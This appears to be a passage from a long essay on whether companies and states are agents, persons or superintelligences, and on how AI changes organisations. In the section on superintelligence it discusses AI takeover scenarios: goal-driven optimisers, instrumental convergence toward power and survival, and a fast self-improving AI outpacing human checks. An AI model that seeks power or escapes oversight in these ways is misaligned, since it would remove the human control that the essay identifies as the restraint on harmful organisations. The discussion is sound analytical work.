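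Spiegel bases her individualism on evolution. She draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who thinks early humans first learned to pursue joint goals with partners they knew, because they had to hunt together or starve. He thinks their descendants came to follow norms they shared with strangers about 150,000 years ago, as groups grew. Spiegel sees no need to add group minds if individuals who adjust to each other can explain organised behaviour. In the discursive dilemma, she says, a committee with inconsistent majorities has failed to form a joint view. Its members go along with some result anyway, and theorists could look for voting rules with looser requirements that most members would accept.

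A realist can answer that agreeing to a procedure is different from agreeing with its result. In the case with three conditions, the members' agreement to be bound explains why the bank lends the money, but none of them believes that the loan is sound. The bank's other staff will still treat it as sound when they set money aside for losses or consider the baker's next application. The committee's minutes are therefore a better guide to what those staff will do than the members' private opinions, which might be misleading.

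Individualists have a good reply, which is that members may not vote honestly. In the first case, the property specialist thinks the earnings are sufficient but wants the bank to refuse. If he votes against the earnings as well, that condition fails by two votes to one and the bank refuses. Nobody could predict this without knowing what he wanted, so the explanation has to refer to individuals after all.

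List's argument from explanation seems much stronger for routine decisions in large organisations than for decisions that a few people make together. Knowing the members of a small committee helps to predict its vote. But anyone who knew the policy, the interest rate and the baker's accounts could have predicted her original refusal, and knowing the private wishes of the staff would have added almost nothing.

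Spiegel's comparison with physics is less convincing. Physicists can derive the simpler laws of thermodynamics from statistical mechanics, which deals with the behaviour of individual particles. She thinks talk of group agents is a convenient shorthand in the same way. But nobody concludes from the physics that a kettle has no temperature. A realist can accept that a full account of the members would explain everything the bank does, and still believe the bank has goals. Spiegel's objection to List and Pettit's comparison of members with neurons is stronger, because we have separate reasons to believe in people's minds but no such reasons to believe in a bank's.

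Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of an agent. A simple robot meets List's three conditions, and it would be odd to exclude a bank. Velasquez thinks an agent must have a conscious mind, which would rule out both. By List's less demanding definition, many organisations probably do have beliefs and goals of their own, but this is much less than people usually mean by having a mind.

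### Group agents, AI and responsibility

List describes group agents as a special case of AI that runs on social hardware. He relies on the view that something is an agent because of how it works, not what it is made of, so agents can be biological, electronic or social. He also notes that people make up a group agent, whereas they usually only design an AI system and start it. A bank cannot lend unless somebody in it acts, but an AI system may need little or no human participation once it is running.

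List's main concern is who should answer for harm. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the legal proceedings did not hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List calls this a responsibility gap and expects autonomous AI systems to produce more of them, because a system may do damage even when its developers, owners and operators all took proper care.

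List thinks the company itself can fill the gap, for example by paying a fine or losing its permission to operate, but only if it is fit to be held responsible. The gap alone isn't enough, because a hurricane also does damage for which nobody is to blame, and it makes no sense to blame the hurricane. To be fit for responsibility, something must be able to make judgements about right and wrong and respond to them, have the information this requires, and control its choices. List thinks a company with working compliance departments and ethics committees can meet these conditions, and an AI system could in principle. He therefore proposes that regulators allow powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if they are set up to meet the conditions. He would apply the same test to autonomous AI systems, unless particular people or companies take full responsibility for what the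 systems do. Individuals would still answer for their own part in carrying out, authorising or designing the conduct.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to take over liability plausibly fills a responsibility gap only if holding the group responsible is already justified on other grounds. This second point is strong, because an insurer that agrees to pay for a crash isn't at fault just because it agreed to pay.

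Spiegel objects to punishing companies at all on realist grounds. She cites the roughly $5 billion penalty that US regulators imposed on Facebook after the firm Cambridge Analytica collected data on some 87 million users. The cost may have fallen on investors who knew nothing, or on employees who later lost their jobs. That harm is real, but fining a parent also hurts the children, and few people conclude that parents can't be guilty. List and Pettit answer that punishing only individuals would leave a badly designed organisation in place. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) accordingly supports civil and even criminal liability for companies.

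If companies can be guilty, it may seem that they should also have rights. *Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote?* argues against the realists that if corporations really are moral agents, they meet the requirements for voting. List can resist this argument because he separates derivative rights, which serve some other good, from rights that something has because it matters in itself. A university, for example, needs the right to sign contracts so that it can teach people, not because the university itself matters. List would give companies and AI systems only derivative rights, and only where this benefits people or other beings that matter in themselves. Giving companies a vote would therefore need to be good for human beings, which is hard to believe.

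### What the law means by a person

The law treats companies as persons, but this doesn't show that they are agents. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes several theories of corporate personality. On the aggregate theory, a corporation is a group of people who have agreed to act as one for convenience, and "person" is shorthand for their arrangements. Fiction and concession theories trace corporate personality to the state. In 1819 the US Supreme Court called the corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". Realist theories hold that corporations acquire interests and identities of their own, which the law then recognises. Chesterman says that in practice states decide whom to recognise, and he quotes the philosopher John Dewey's remark that courts and legislators sometimes do so without any theory.

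States have also given legal personality to temples in India and a river in New Zealand, though the river has no goals. A well-organised smuggling ring may have beliefs, goals and a capacity to act without being a legal person. Fourie adds that some legal persons cannot act in law. A newborn baby, for example, has rights but cannot sign a contract.

Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and, for now, none should. He rejects the comparison with companies because a company is made up of people, and its decisions can ultimately be traced to them. That reason would apply less well to a company with no human members. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for an accident, and the car might own nothing. List replies to similar worries that legal personality for AI need not excuse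 anyone, just as a company's personality does not excuse its directors. The two partly agree, since List also doubts that AI systems with limited autonomy should be legal persons. Chesterman still seems right about the practical risk, because a victim gains little from suing a defendant with no money.

### Could a country be conscious?

Having goals in List's sense also differs from having experiences. Eric Schwitzgebel's *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015) is the best-known argument that a large group might have both. Materialists believe consciousness comes from matter organised in the right way. Schwitzgebel asks them to imagine intelligent aliens whose brain is spread across detachable limbs that signal to each other, and others whose heads contain millions of ants instead of neurons. If these aliens talked and behaved as we do, it would look like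 prejudice to deny they were conscious just because of what they were made of or how their parts were spaced.

Schwitzgebel then asks what the United States lacks, considered as a physical thing whose parts include its people. Those parts exchange huge amounts of information. The country monitors itself, represents itself to others, and responds to threats and opportunities. He can't find anything that rabbits and the imagined aliens have, and the United States lacks, that materialists usually think sufficient for consciousness. He concludes that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. A reader who finds this absurd may decide instead that something is wrong with materialism.

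One reply is that a conscious being cannot be made of other conscious beings. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to how far a system works as a whole and not as separate parts. It holds that where systems overlap, only the most integrated one is conscious, so the citizens are conscious and the country isn't. But this rule has the strange consequence that if a country's communications became integrated enough, its citizens would lose consciousness, even if they went on talking and working as before. François Kammerer (2015) proposed a narrower rule, which excludes a group only if its conscious members stand in a certain functional relation to the whole. This avoids some of the odd results, but such a rule needs support from a theory of consciousness that was not designed to exclude countries.

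List's reply is empirical. He argues that, on current neuroscience, consciousness occurs only in highly integrated systems with massive, high-bandwidth internal feedback, of the kind found in the mammalian cortex, and that existing companies have nothing like it. This is the most promising reply because it depends on something researchers could measure. However, List relies mainly on Tononi's theory, which many neuroscientists dispute, although he says other theories may support the same conclusion. Nobody knows how much integration is enough, or whether the richness of messages between people could make up for their being slower than signals between neurons. List also thinks that only something with at least the potential for experience can matter in itself. So if he is right about the neuroscience, closing a bank may harm its staff and customers but cannot harm the bank in any way that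 matters for its own sake.

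## Are large companies and states already superintelligent?

An organisation can have goals of its own and still be bad at achieving them. A bank aims to make sound loans, but it may choose them no better than one experienced lender would with enough time. Whether companies and states are superintelligent depends on how far their abilities exceed those of people.

Two science-fiction writers made the best-known case in December 2017. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Stross (2018) calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He dates their invention to between 1553 and 1844, when Britain began to let anyone register a company as a separate legal person. In his account, a company pursues goals and replaces its staff much as a body replaces its cells. It can remove even a chief executive who damages the business.

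Stross was answering Elon Musk's fear of a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which improves itself until it can turn all the metal in the solar system into them. Stross thinks we already live among such machines. Companies make different things, such as cars, beer or insurance policies, but they all pursue money because they would go out of business without it. AI researchers use the term instrumental convergence for this pattern, in which agents with very different final goals have reasons to seek the same intermediate things, such as money, power and survival. Stross's main example is the car industry, along with the oil, road-building and insurance businesses around it. He blames this system for sprawling suburbs, military occupations in oil-producing countries and about 1.25 million road deaths a year.

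*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts from another of Musk's examples, an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that a machine could be clever enough to do this yet never ask whether it should. Then he noticed that corporations behave the same way. The people who run them can presumably reflect on what they are doing, but he believes that capitalism doesn't reward this habit and gradually erodes it. He concluded that technologists who fear a ruthless AI are imagining something like their own companies, and that their fear, though sincere, is not evidence that the threat is real.

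The psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepted the comparison between companies and AI but not Chiang's conclusion. His Slate Star Codex essay *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) puts companies and future AI in a class of "non-human optimizers" that also includes evolution. He observes that everyone who works at Facebook knows people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He thinks Chiang's argument about AI is like trying to settle whether black holes exist by pointing out that the Pentagon's budget resembles one. Alexander is right about this, and if companies can know what people value and ignore it, that is a reason to worry more about AI.

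In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace uses the comparison to test the usual argument for AI catastrophe. The argument has three steps. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals. Achieving those goals would probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe, because we don't know how to specify good goals or reliably instil them. Enough systems with bad goals could then take control of the future. Grace replaces the AI systems with corporations and finds that most of the argument still applies. Companies pursue goals, nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goals people want, and a company that pursued only revenue might gain influence until it could openly harm society. But hardly anyone expects companies to wipe out humanity, so the argument seems to prove too much.

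Grace expects people to object that companies are made of humans, or that they aren't clever or coherent enough. She replies that the argument about AI must then include these points and show that AI is different. Her demand is fair even if companies aren't superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, because by "superhuman" she means only somewhat more capable than the most capable person. She still regards existential risk from AI as a reasonable concern. Meeting her demand requires knowing which abilities companies lack.

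### Work that divides and work that does not

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky goes through those abilities one at a time in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work about AI alignment. Companies do best at work that many people can do at the same time. Boeing's best airliner is probably far better than anything a single Boeing engineer could design. AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI risk, adds the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. States can do this on an even larger scale. The American Moon landing programme employed about 400,000 people at its height, and one person could not have made noticeable progress on it in a lifetime.

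Projects like these split into pieces small enough for one specialist, as long as the specialists agree on how the pieces fit together. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, argues that specialisation gives an organisation superhuman breadth but not superhuman height. No one person could be so good at engines, aerodynamics and electronics at once, but the engine team still does the kind of thinking a good engine designer does.

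Yudkowsky's contrasting example is a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at the board game Go in 2010. It could reach a high human standard by letting the strongest player on its staff play. But her colleagues could not help her play much better, and the company would lose to the world champion. If it hired the champion, it would play only as well as the champion.

He also cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat "the World", a large crowd of people who discussed the position online and voted on each move. The game is weak evidence about companies, because a sensible company would put a few strong players in charge rather than vote on every move. But the general point is plausible, since choosing a good move requires somebody to take in the whole position, and five people who each understand a fifth of it can't replace one person who understands it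 all.

Some scientific work may be similar. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, and an organisation that wanted the theory would look for an Einstein instead. A state that educates fifty million people has a good chance of finding the few who can do such work. That is a real ability, but the quality of the thinking is still limited to that of the best person the state finds.

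*Intelligence explosion in organizations*, a forum post, quotes Luke Muehlhauser, who used to run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as saying that a superhuman agent should match people at just about every skill, from composing music to proving theorems, and that no organisation does. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* answers that only the skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count. That standard is too generous, because even a pocket calculator has every skill its purpose requires. Muehlhauser's objection is much stronger against an oil company than against a large state, which may well employ composers and mathematicians as well as drilling engineers.

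The same post counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation, which makes a big difference to the Go example. By 2016 a company could play Go better than nearly anyone alive, because Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had built AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol that year. If AlphaGo was part of the company, the company had become superhuman at a task its staff could not divide among themselves. Yudkowsky's choice of 2010 avoids this complication. The limits he describes apply to groups of people, so they apply to an organisation only to the extent that people do its thinking.

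### Choosing the best of many ideas

A group can also outperform its members on a task that they cannot divide, by having everyone propose an idea and using the best one. Miles simulated this and found that each additional person helps less than the one before.

The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Suppose that the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, in which about one idea in six is more than one standard deviation above the average. If n people each have one idea, independently of each other, the best of them will on average lie roughly

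√(2 ln n)

standard deviations above the mean. This formula gives the right pattern for large n but overshoots by about half a standard deviation at the sizes in the table below, which uses more exact values. The numbers are an illustration, and nobody measured them in a real organisation.

| Number of ideas | Best idea, if all are independent | Best idea, if people think alike | Idea chosen by a fallible judge |
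|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The second column shows the most favourable case. Asking 10,000 times as many people, a million instead of a hundred, doesn't quite double the advantage over an average idea. On a scale like IQ, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best idea would rise from 138 to 173. This is still a large gain, and Miles accepts that a team of a thousand working this way would be superintelligent in a sense, because even its worst choices would be ideas that one person hardly ever has. But the team would never have an idea that no human could have.

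Miles points out that the favourable case is unrealistic because people's ideas are not independent. Colleagues often have the same training and read the same reports. The third column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between any two people's ideas, which multiplies every figure by √0.5. With that correlation, a million people do only about as well as 2,000 people who think independently.

The group must also recognise the best idea when somebody suggests it. The last column again assumes independent ideas, but the judge's ratings correlate at only 0.5 with the ideas' true quality, which halves every figure in the second column. Choosing from a million ideas, this judge does slightly worse than a perfect judge choosing from a hundred. On these assumptions, a company with a hundred ideas would gain more from perfect judgement at the top than from collecting 10,000 times as many ideas.

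Miles gives the example of move 37 in one of AlphaGo's games against Lee. A commentator first thought it was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. Miles thinks a company of human Go players would never have made that move, because even if someone had proposed it, the people in charge would have rejected it. He adds that anyone can tell a rocket design is bad after the rocket explodes, but that spotting the fault in the blueprints takes much the same skill as designing a good rocket.

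How much this matters depends on how easily options can be tested. A company can show customers two versions of a web page and compare the sales, without anyone having to understand why one works better. Similarly, a hundred firms in an economy can each try a different idea, and investors can abandon the ones that fail. A government choosing how to respond to an invasion gets only one attempt, so the quality of its decision depends much more on whether its leaders can recognise good advice.

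### Speed, self-improvement and strategy

A company has no basic advantage in speed over its staff, Yudkowsky argues, because adding people doesn't make any of them think faster. It can finish a large job sooner by sharing it out, as Radner's clerks did with their column of figures, but only the parts of the job that people can do at the same time. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence, then n people can speed it up by a factor of at most

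1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

a formula that computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work is sequential, a hundred people finish about nine times sooner than one person, and a million people don't quite finish ten times sooner.

Miles explains the difference by comparing a slow internet connection with a box of disks sent by post. The box delivers far more data per day, but the first byte takes days to arrive. Likewise, the bank can process thousands of loans at once, but the baker still has to wait while the analyst reads her accounts and the manager reads the analyst's work. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why companies can be controlled, since even governments can sometimes move fast enough to deal with them. AI software could both handle many tasks at once and finish each one quickly.

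Yudkowsky also doubts that companies do much to make themselves more intelligent. He cites as evidence how few have set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on, for example, whether a product will ship on time. He suspects that managers dislike these markets because the results are often embarrassing. More fundamentally, a company's intelligence comes almost entirely from its employees' brains, which it cannot redesign. Attempts to improve how it thinks tend to produce more rules and paperwork. An AI that could rewrite its own basic methods might gain much more from each improvement and use that gain to make the next one.

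The shortage of prediction markets is weak evidence, because companies have many other ways to improve their decisions. *Intelligence explosion in organizations* mentions hiring analysts, buying computing power and paying for AI research. Yudkowsky's argument was strong when people did nearly all of a company's thinking, because these additions could make little difference. The argument weakens as software, which a company can upgrade, does more of the thinking.

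He rates companies lowest on strategy. He describes corporate strategy as more like Go than like designing an airliner, and thinks companies are usually worse at it than their smartest employee and often worse than their own chief executive. His test is whether a person can see a better plan than the company's, and often someone can. By contrast, reliably predicting changes in a large company's share price is very hard, because anyone who found a way to do it would trade on it until the opportunity disappeared. The share price may fall when the company does something foolish, in which case the market's estimate of the company was better than the company's plan.

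This claim seems broadly right, but Yudkowsky gives no data for it, and hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. In a company of 100,000 people, somebody will have opposed almost any decision, so whenever a decision goes badly, somebody will turn out to have known better. To show that the company is worse than its smartest employee, one would have to pick that employee beforehand and compare many of their predictions with the company's decisions. Even if the employee did better, the company might struggle to identify such a person in time to benefit.

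Yudkowsky adds that companies rarely do anything beyond human comprehension. Unless they have secret scientific knowledge, other people can usually work out what they might do, whereas a far more intelligent AI could use tactics no human has imagined. This difference matters to anyone trying to stop them. A regulator may be slower and less wealthy than a bank, but it employs people who can understand what the bank is doing.

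On this evidence, large companies and states are far better than any individual at work that can be divided among people, but not much better than their best members at other work. AISafety.info says that, of the kinds of superintelligence, companies come closest to the collective kind, and that they lack the speed and quality of thought the other kinds require. But most of the evidence is well-chosen examples, and psychologists have tried to measure group ability more systematically.

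### Woolley's experiments on groups

Psychologists judge the intelligence of groups by a general ability that shows up across many tasks. This standard goes back to experiments by Anita Woolley and colleagues in 2010. They called the ability *c*, for collective intelligence, by analogy with *g*, or general intelligence, which summarises how well a person does across different mental tests.

According to Rowe and colleagues, 40 groups of three people did five tasks in the first study, and 152 groups of two to five people did ten tasks in the second. Tasks in this line of research include solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, planning a shopping trip and unscrambling words. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why scores on different tasks rise and fall together. One factor accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in scores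 in the first study and 44 per cent in the second.

If five tasks had nothing in common, each would contribute a fifth of the total variation, so the largest factor would still account for at least 20 per cent. In a sample of only 40 groups, chance might raise that to around 30 per cent. The 43 per cent in the first study corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.3 between one task and another. This means that groups good at one task tend to be good at others, but a group can still be excellent at puzzles and poor at planning.

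The groups then attempted another task that the researchers had not used to calculate *c*. In the first study this was a game of draughts against a computer, and *c* had a correlation of 0.52 with the result. In the second it was an architectural design problem, and the correlation was 0.28. The members' average intelligence had a weaker correlation with the result, about 0.18 in both studies, which could have arisen by chance. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* reports that groups with a higher *c* took more equal turns in conversation and had members who were better at reading emotions. These groups also tended to include more women, and members' scores for reading emotions explained this difference.

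If this holds up, employers could choose or train good teams instead of hiring clever individuals. Woolley and her collaborators have replicated the main result several times. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, a single factor explained 49 per cent of the variation among groups meeting face to face and 41 per cent among groups that could only type to each other.

Rowe and colleagues found 19 independent samples, of which only 7 came from teams without Woolley or her co-authors. Her group reproduced *c* in every attempt, while the other teams' attempts all failed at least in part. About 80 per cent of the studies were too small to reliably detect the relationships being tested. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson had earlier reanalysed six samples and concluded that the data did not support a general factor that explains much of the variation across a wide range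 of group tasks.

The average correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on separate tasks, from Rowe and colleagues' meta-analysis, is also quite uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.40. In the five samples that also measured individual intelligence, members' average IQ had a correlation of only 0.06 with their group's performance, which seems to favour Woolley. But three older meta-analyses, which covered a much wider range of group work, put this correlation at about 0.28. Rowe and colleagues advise employers to keep using individual tests until there is better evidence for *c*.

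Another criticism is that *c* may just be a measure of the members' individual intelligence. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, quoted in *High-performing teams*, found that the members' average IQ "accounted for around 80% of group-IQ differences". This is hard to reconcile with Woolley's finding that average IQ and *c* had correlations of less than 0.2. Because so many of the samples are small, it isn't clear who is right. There are also problems with the test of social sensitivity, which asks people to identify emotions from photographs of eyes. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence* notes that most healthy adults may score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them well.

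None of this research can show that groups are superintelligent, whichever side is right about *c*. The factor ranks groups against each other, as IQ ranks people, and the top-ranked group might still do worse than one gifted person working alone. The groups also had at most six members, who worked together for an hour or two. Boeing's advantage over a single engineer comes from thousands of people, decades of records and a division of labour that took years to work out, so these experiments leave out most of what makes large organisations capable.

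### Profit, paperclips and cigarettes

A company could be far from superintelligent and still pursue goals like those of a dangerous AI. Stross and Chiang care more about this resemblance than about how capable companies are. Stross qualifies the comparison by saying that real companies have several aims at once, including profit, expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge. Yudkowsky would add that companies sometimes fight to survive but sometimes act as if their executives were too lazy to bother, which a paperclip maximiser would never do.

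The tobacco industry is a good test because it is hard to think of a legal business that has done more harm for profit. Its product kills up to half of its long-term users. By the early 1950s researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954 American cigarette companies published a statement in hundreds of newspapers that disputed the evidence and promised to put people's health before every other consideration. In 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. The World Health Organization usually estimates that tobacco killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century.

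Yudkowsky agrees that tobacco companies have acted psychopathically towards the outside world, but he points out that they consist entirely of humans, who might balk at being turned into paperclips. Although a board of directors could conceivably end up pressing a button that destroys everyone, including the board, companies very rarely act against the personal interests of all their executives, employees and shareholders at once. An AI with a single goal would not be restrained by such interests.

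Human members protect well against harms that they would suffer themselves or have to inflict in person, but poorly against harms that are slow, statistical and far away. Tobacco companies caused the second kind. Smoking killed customers decades after their first cigarette, and nobody could say for certain which deaths the companies had caused. A salesman could work for forty years without knowingly harming anyone he had met, and could tell himself that the science was unsettled, as his employer kept saying.

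The second restraint on Yudkowsky's list is that executives can suffer personally for what a company does. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the company would get most of the benefit, but the people who arranged the murder would risk prison. They therefore have a strong reason not to do it, even if it would be profitable for the company. This restraint works best for crimes that a court can trace to particular people. Kessler's case was civil, so no executive risked prison. An appeals court had also already ruled that the government could not use the case to recover the companies' past profits.

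Companies also have to deal with rivals, trading partners and governments, all run by people who think at the same speed and are often just as clever. Yudkowsky sees this as a major difference between companies and an AI that pulls ahead of everyone else. He imagines two AI projects two months apart. If the leading system began to think and improve itself much faster than people can, its two-month lead might become overwhelming, and it would no longer need to bargain with anyone.

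Equally powerful rivals protect the public only if their interests differ, though. The American cigarette companies competed fiercely for smokers but cooperated to mislead them, because the truth would have hurt all the companies. Governments also gained from cigarette sales, since they taxed every packet. Much of the effective opposition eventually came from US states that were paying to treat sick smokers. In 1998 the companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on advertising.

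Stross describes how such restraints fail even when a regulator exists. Regulators need people who understand an industry, and most of those people come from the industry. In 2017 the head of the US communications regulator was a former lawyer for Verizon, one of the largest companies it oversees. Rules also arrive late. A European rule requiring websites to warn visitors about cookies, small files that can track them, took effect only in 2011, when many sites were already tracking people in other ways. And companies lobby or bribe the people who write the rules. But regulation partly succeeded in Stross's own history of the car, giving us seat belts, crumple zones and cleaner exhausts.

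Restraints on companies have therefore failed often and the failures have done enormous harm, but so far people have still been able to respond. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, and fewer than 12 per cent did by the early 2020s. Tobacco companies lost slowly to doctors, courts and legislators, who had half a century to learn what they were dealing with. This partly answers Grace. Companies can have bad goals and great influence without destroying humanity because they are slow, their opponents can understand them, and they need the cooperation of people who would also suffer in a catastrophe. Anyone who argues that AI will be worse should explain which of these conditions they expect AI to remove.

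States fit the comparison less well than companies do. A government writes the laws that its officials might break, often has legal immunity, and usually faces no rival of equal power inside its own borders. The worst governments of the twentieth century killed tens of millions of their own citizens without being any cleverer than other governments. Foreign powers sometimes stopped them. Otherwise, the main restraint was that they needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate if enough of them acted together. This restraint works only as long as the state needs those people.

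## What does AI change inside a company?

Until recently, people did nearly all of a company's thinking, so the company could think no faster than they could. AI now does part of that work. The effect depends partly on why companies exist, because automating some jobs may weaken or strengthen the reasons for gathering people into one organisation.

The economist Ronald Coase gave the standard account of those reasons in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). He asked why anyone takes orders from a manager if markets coordinate people so well. The bank could hire one freelance analyst to work out the baker's cover and another to write the letter. Coase answered that using a market has costs. The bank would have to find out what each job should cost, bargain over it and write a contract, then do it all again for the next borrower. An employment contract replaces thousands of these deals with one,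 in which the analyst accepts a salary and agrees to do what the manager asks, within limits.

Organising people has costs too, and Coase thought they rise as a company grows, because managers lose track of where each person and machine would be most useful. A company therefore grows until doing one more job in-house costs as much as buying it from outside.

AI could lower both costs. Suppose that finding, briefing and paying a freelance analyst costs the bank £40 per file on top of the work itself, while supervising an employed analyst costs £25, so the bank employs its analysts. If AI that writes and checks contracts cuts the cost of using freelancers to £15, and AI that monitors work cuts the cost of supervision to £20, the bank should buy its analysis from outside and shrink. But if supervision falls to £10 instead, the bank should keep its analysts and might even take over work that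 it used to buy. Coase made a similar point in a footnote, where he said the telephone would make firms smaller if it reduced the cost of using markets by more than it reduced the cost of organising. His theory doesn't predict which of these costs AI will reduce more.

*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) applies the same reasoning to teams of AI agents. An agent needs no salary, but when it hands work to another agent, it must also pass on the background. A summary may leave out the evidence behind a figure, or the doubts about it, and somebody then has to check. Liu argues that dividing work among agents is worthwhile only when the gains from specialising, working in parallel and checking outweigh the losses and extra work that handovers cause. Replacing employees with agents would therefore end the bargaining over pay but leave some of the work of organising.

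### Who answers the difficult questions?

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) starts from another scarce resource, the time of people who can solve unusual problems. Most loan officers will never need to value a ferry, so it isn't worth teaching all of them how. They should learn to handle common cases and pass the rest to a manager who has learned to handle rarer ones.

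Suppose each officer deals with one file a day and can settle a share F of files alone. Each officer then sends up 1 − F questions a day on average. If each question takes a share h of the manager's day, whether or not she knows the answer, then n officers fill her day when n × h × (1 − F) = 1. Her span of control, the number of people she can supervise, is therefore

n = 1 / (h(1 − F))

With h = 0.1 and F = 0.8, the span is 50. Fifty officers together send up ten questions a day, and each question takes a tenth of a day to answer.

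AI could double this span to 100 in two ways. An assistant that explains to officers how to assess seasonal businesses might raise F to 0.9, or a tool that summarises files for the manager might halve h to 0.05. With the assistant, officers decide nine files in ten by themselves. With the summaries, each question takes less of the manager's time, so the bank has less reason to train officers to decide without her. If it cut their training and F fell to 0.7, she could still supervise about 67 officers, more than before, but each would decide a smaller share of files alone.

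Nicholas Bloom, Garicano and colleagues tested this prediction in 2014 with data on American and European manufacturers. Software that gave information to workers and plant managers was associated with more autonomy and wider spans of control. Data networks, which made communication easier, were associated with less autonomy. These findings predate language models, which can both answer an officer's question and summarise the file for her manager. AI's general effect on autonomy is therefore hard to predict without knowing which job a company gives it.

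The formula also assumes that each officer handles the same number of files as before. If AI doubles that number without improving anyone's judgement, each officer sends up twice as many questions, and the manager's span falls from 50 to 25. So AI could narrow spans at first and widen them later, once it also answers some of the questions. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) describes a model by Xu and colleagues in which the span of control also doesn't have to move steadily in one direction as AI improves.

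Banerjee and Singh's model predicts flatter companies with fewer middle managers. It assumes that the cost of AI rises no faster with skill than the cost of people does. A senior manager costs far more than a junior one, while a developer can copy a trained AI system cheaply however skilled it is, so under this assumption companies save more by replacing expensive people. Banerjee and Singh call this a premise of the model, not a universal fact. Their prediction depends on the premise, which would fail if, for example, difficult questions required much more computing power or checking.

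Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs extended Garicano's approach in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025). In their model, people differ in how much they know, and computing power can run any number of AI agents, all with the same level of knowledge. If the agents know about as much as a worker did before AI, they take over routine work and people move into answering the questions the agents can't. If the agents know about as much as a manager did, they answer the questions and people move towards routine work. At the bank, loan officers might at first review AI drafts, and later visit bakeries and collect documents while AI decides the hard cases.

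Who gains from AI depends on whether it can work alone. If it can only advise people, it mostly benefits the least knowledgeable, because they can consult it without having to compete with it. AI that can work alone mostly benefits the most knowledgeable people, who can put large numbers of cheap agents to work. Total output is higher when AI can work alone, even though ordinary workers gain less.

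The model's weakest assumption is probably that anyone who can solve a hard problem can also solve every easier one. This is roughly true of people in the same trade but much less true of AI, which may handle an obscure point of tax law and then misread a date on the baker's lease. A company can't simply put such a system at one level of its hierarchy, because someone has to check its answers to easy questions as well as hard ones.

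### Why faster tasks need not make a faster company

These models describe how a company might arrange its staff once it has adjusted to AI. Before then, most companies use AI to speed up particular tasks and leave the rest of the process alone. Suppose a task takes up 30 per cent of a process and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The whole process then runs

1 / (0.7 + 0.3/2.8) ≈ 1.24

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, with AI in place of extra people. If a business loan takes ten working days, three of them for analysis and drafting, AI cuts those three days to just over one. The borrower still waits seven days for a valuation, a missing set of accounts and the next meeting of the committee, so the loan takes about eight days. Even if the analysis took no time at all, the loan would still take seven.

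The figure of 2.8 comes from software development, where researchers can follow work through its stages. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Developers record changes in small bundles called commits. When a piece of work is ready, they submit a pull request, asking colleagues to review the changes and add them to the main version. Occasionally they publish a numbered release for users.

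The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared how their output changed over the following months. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, added together for three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer watches, and agents that work alone.

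| What the researchers counted | Output as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

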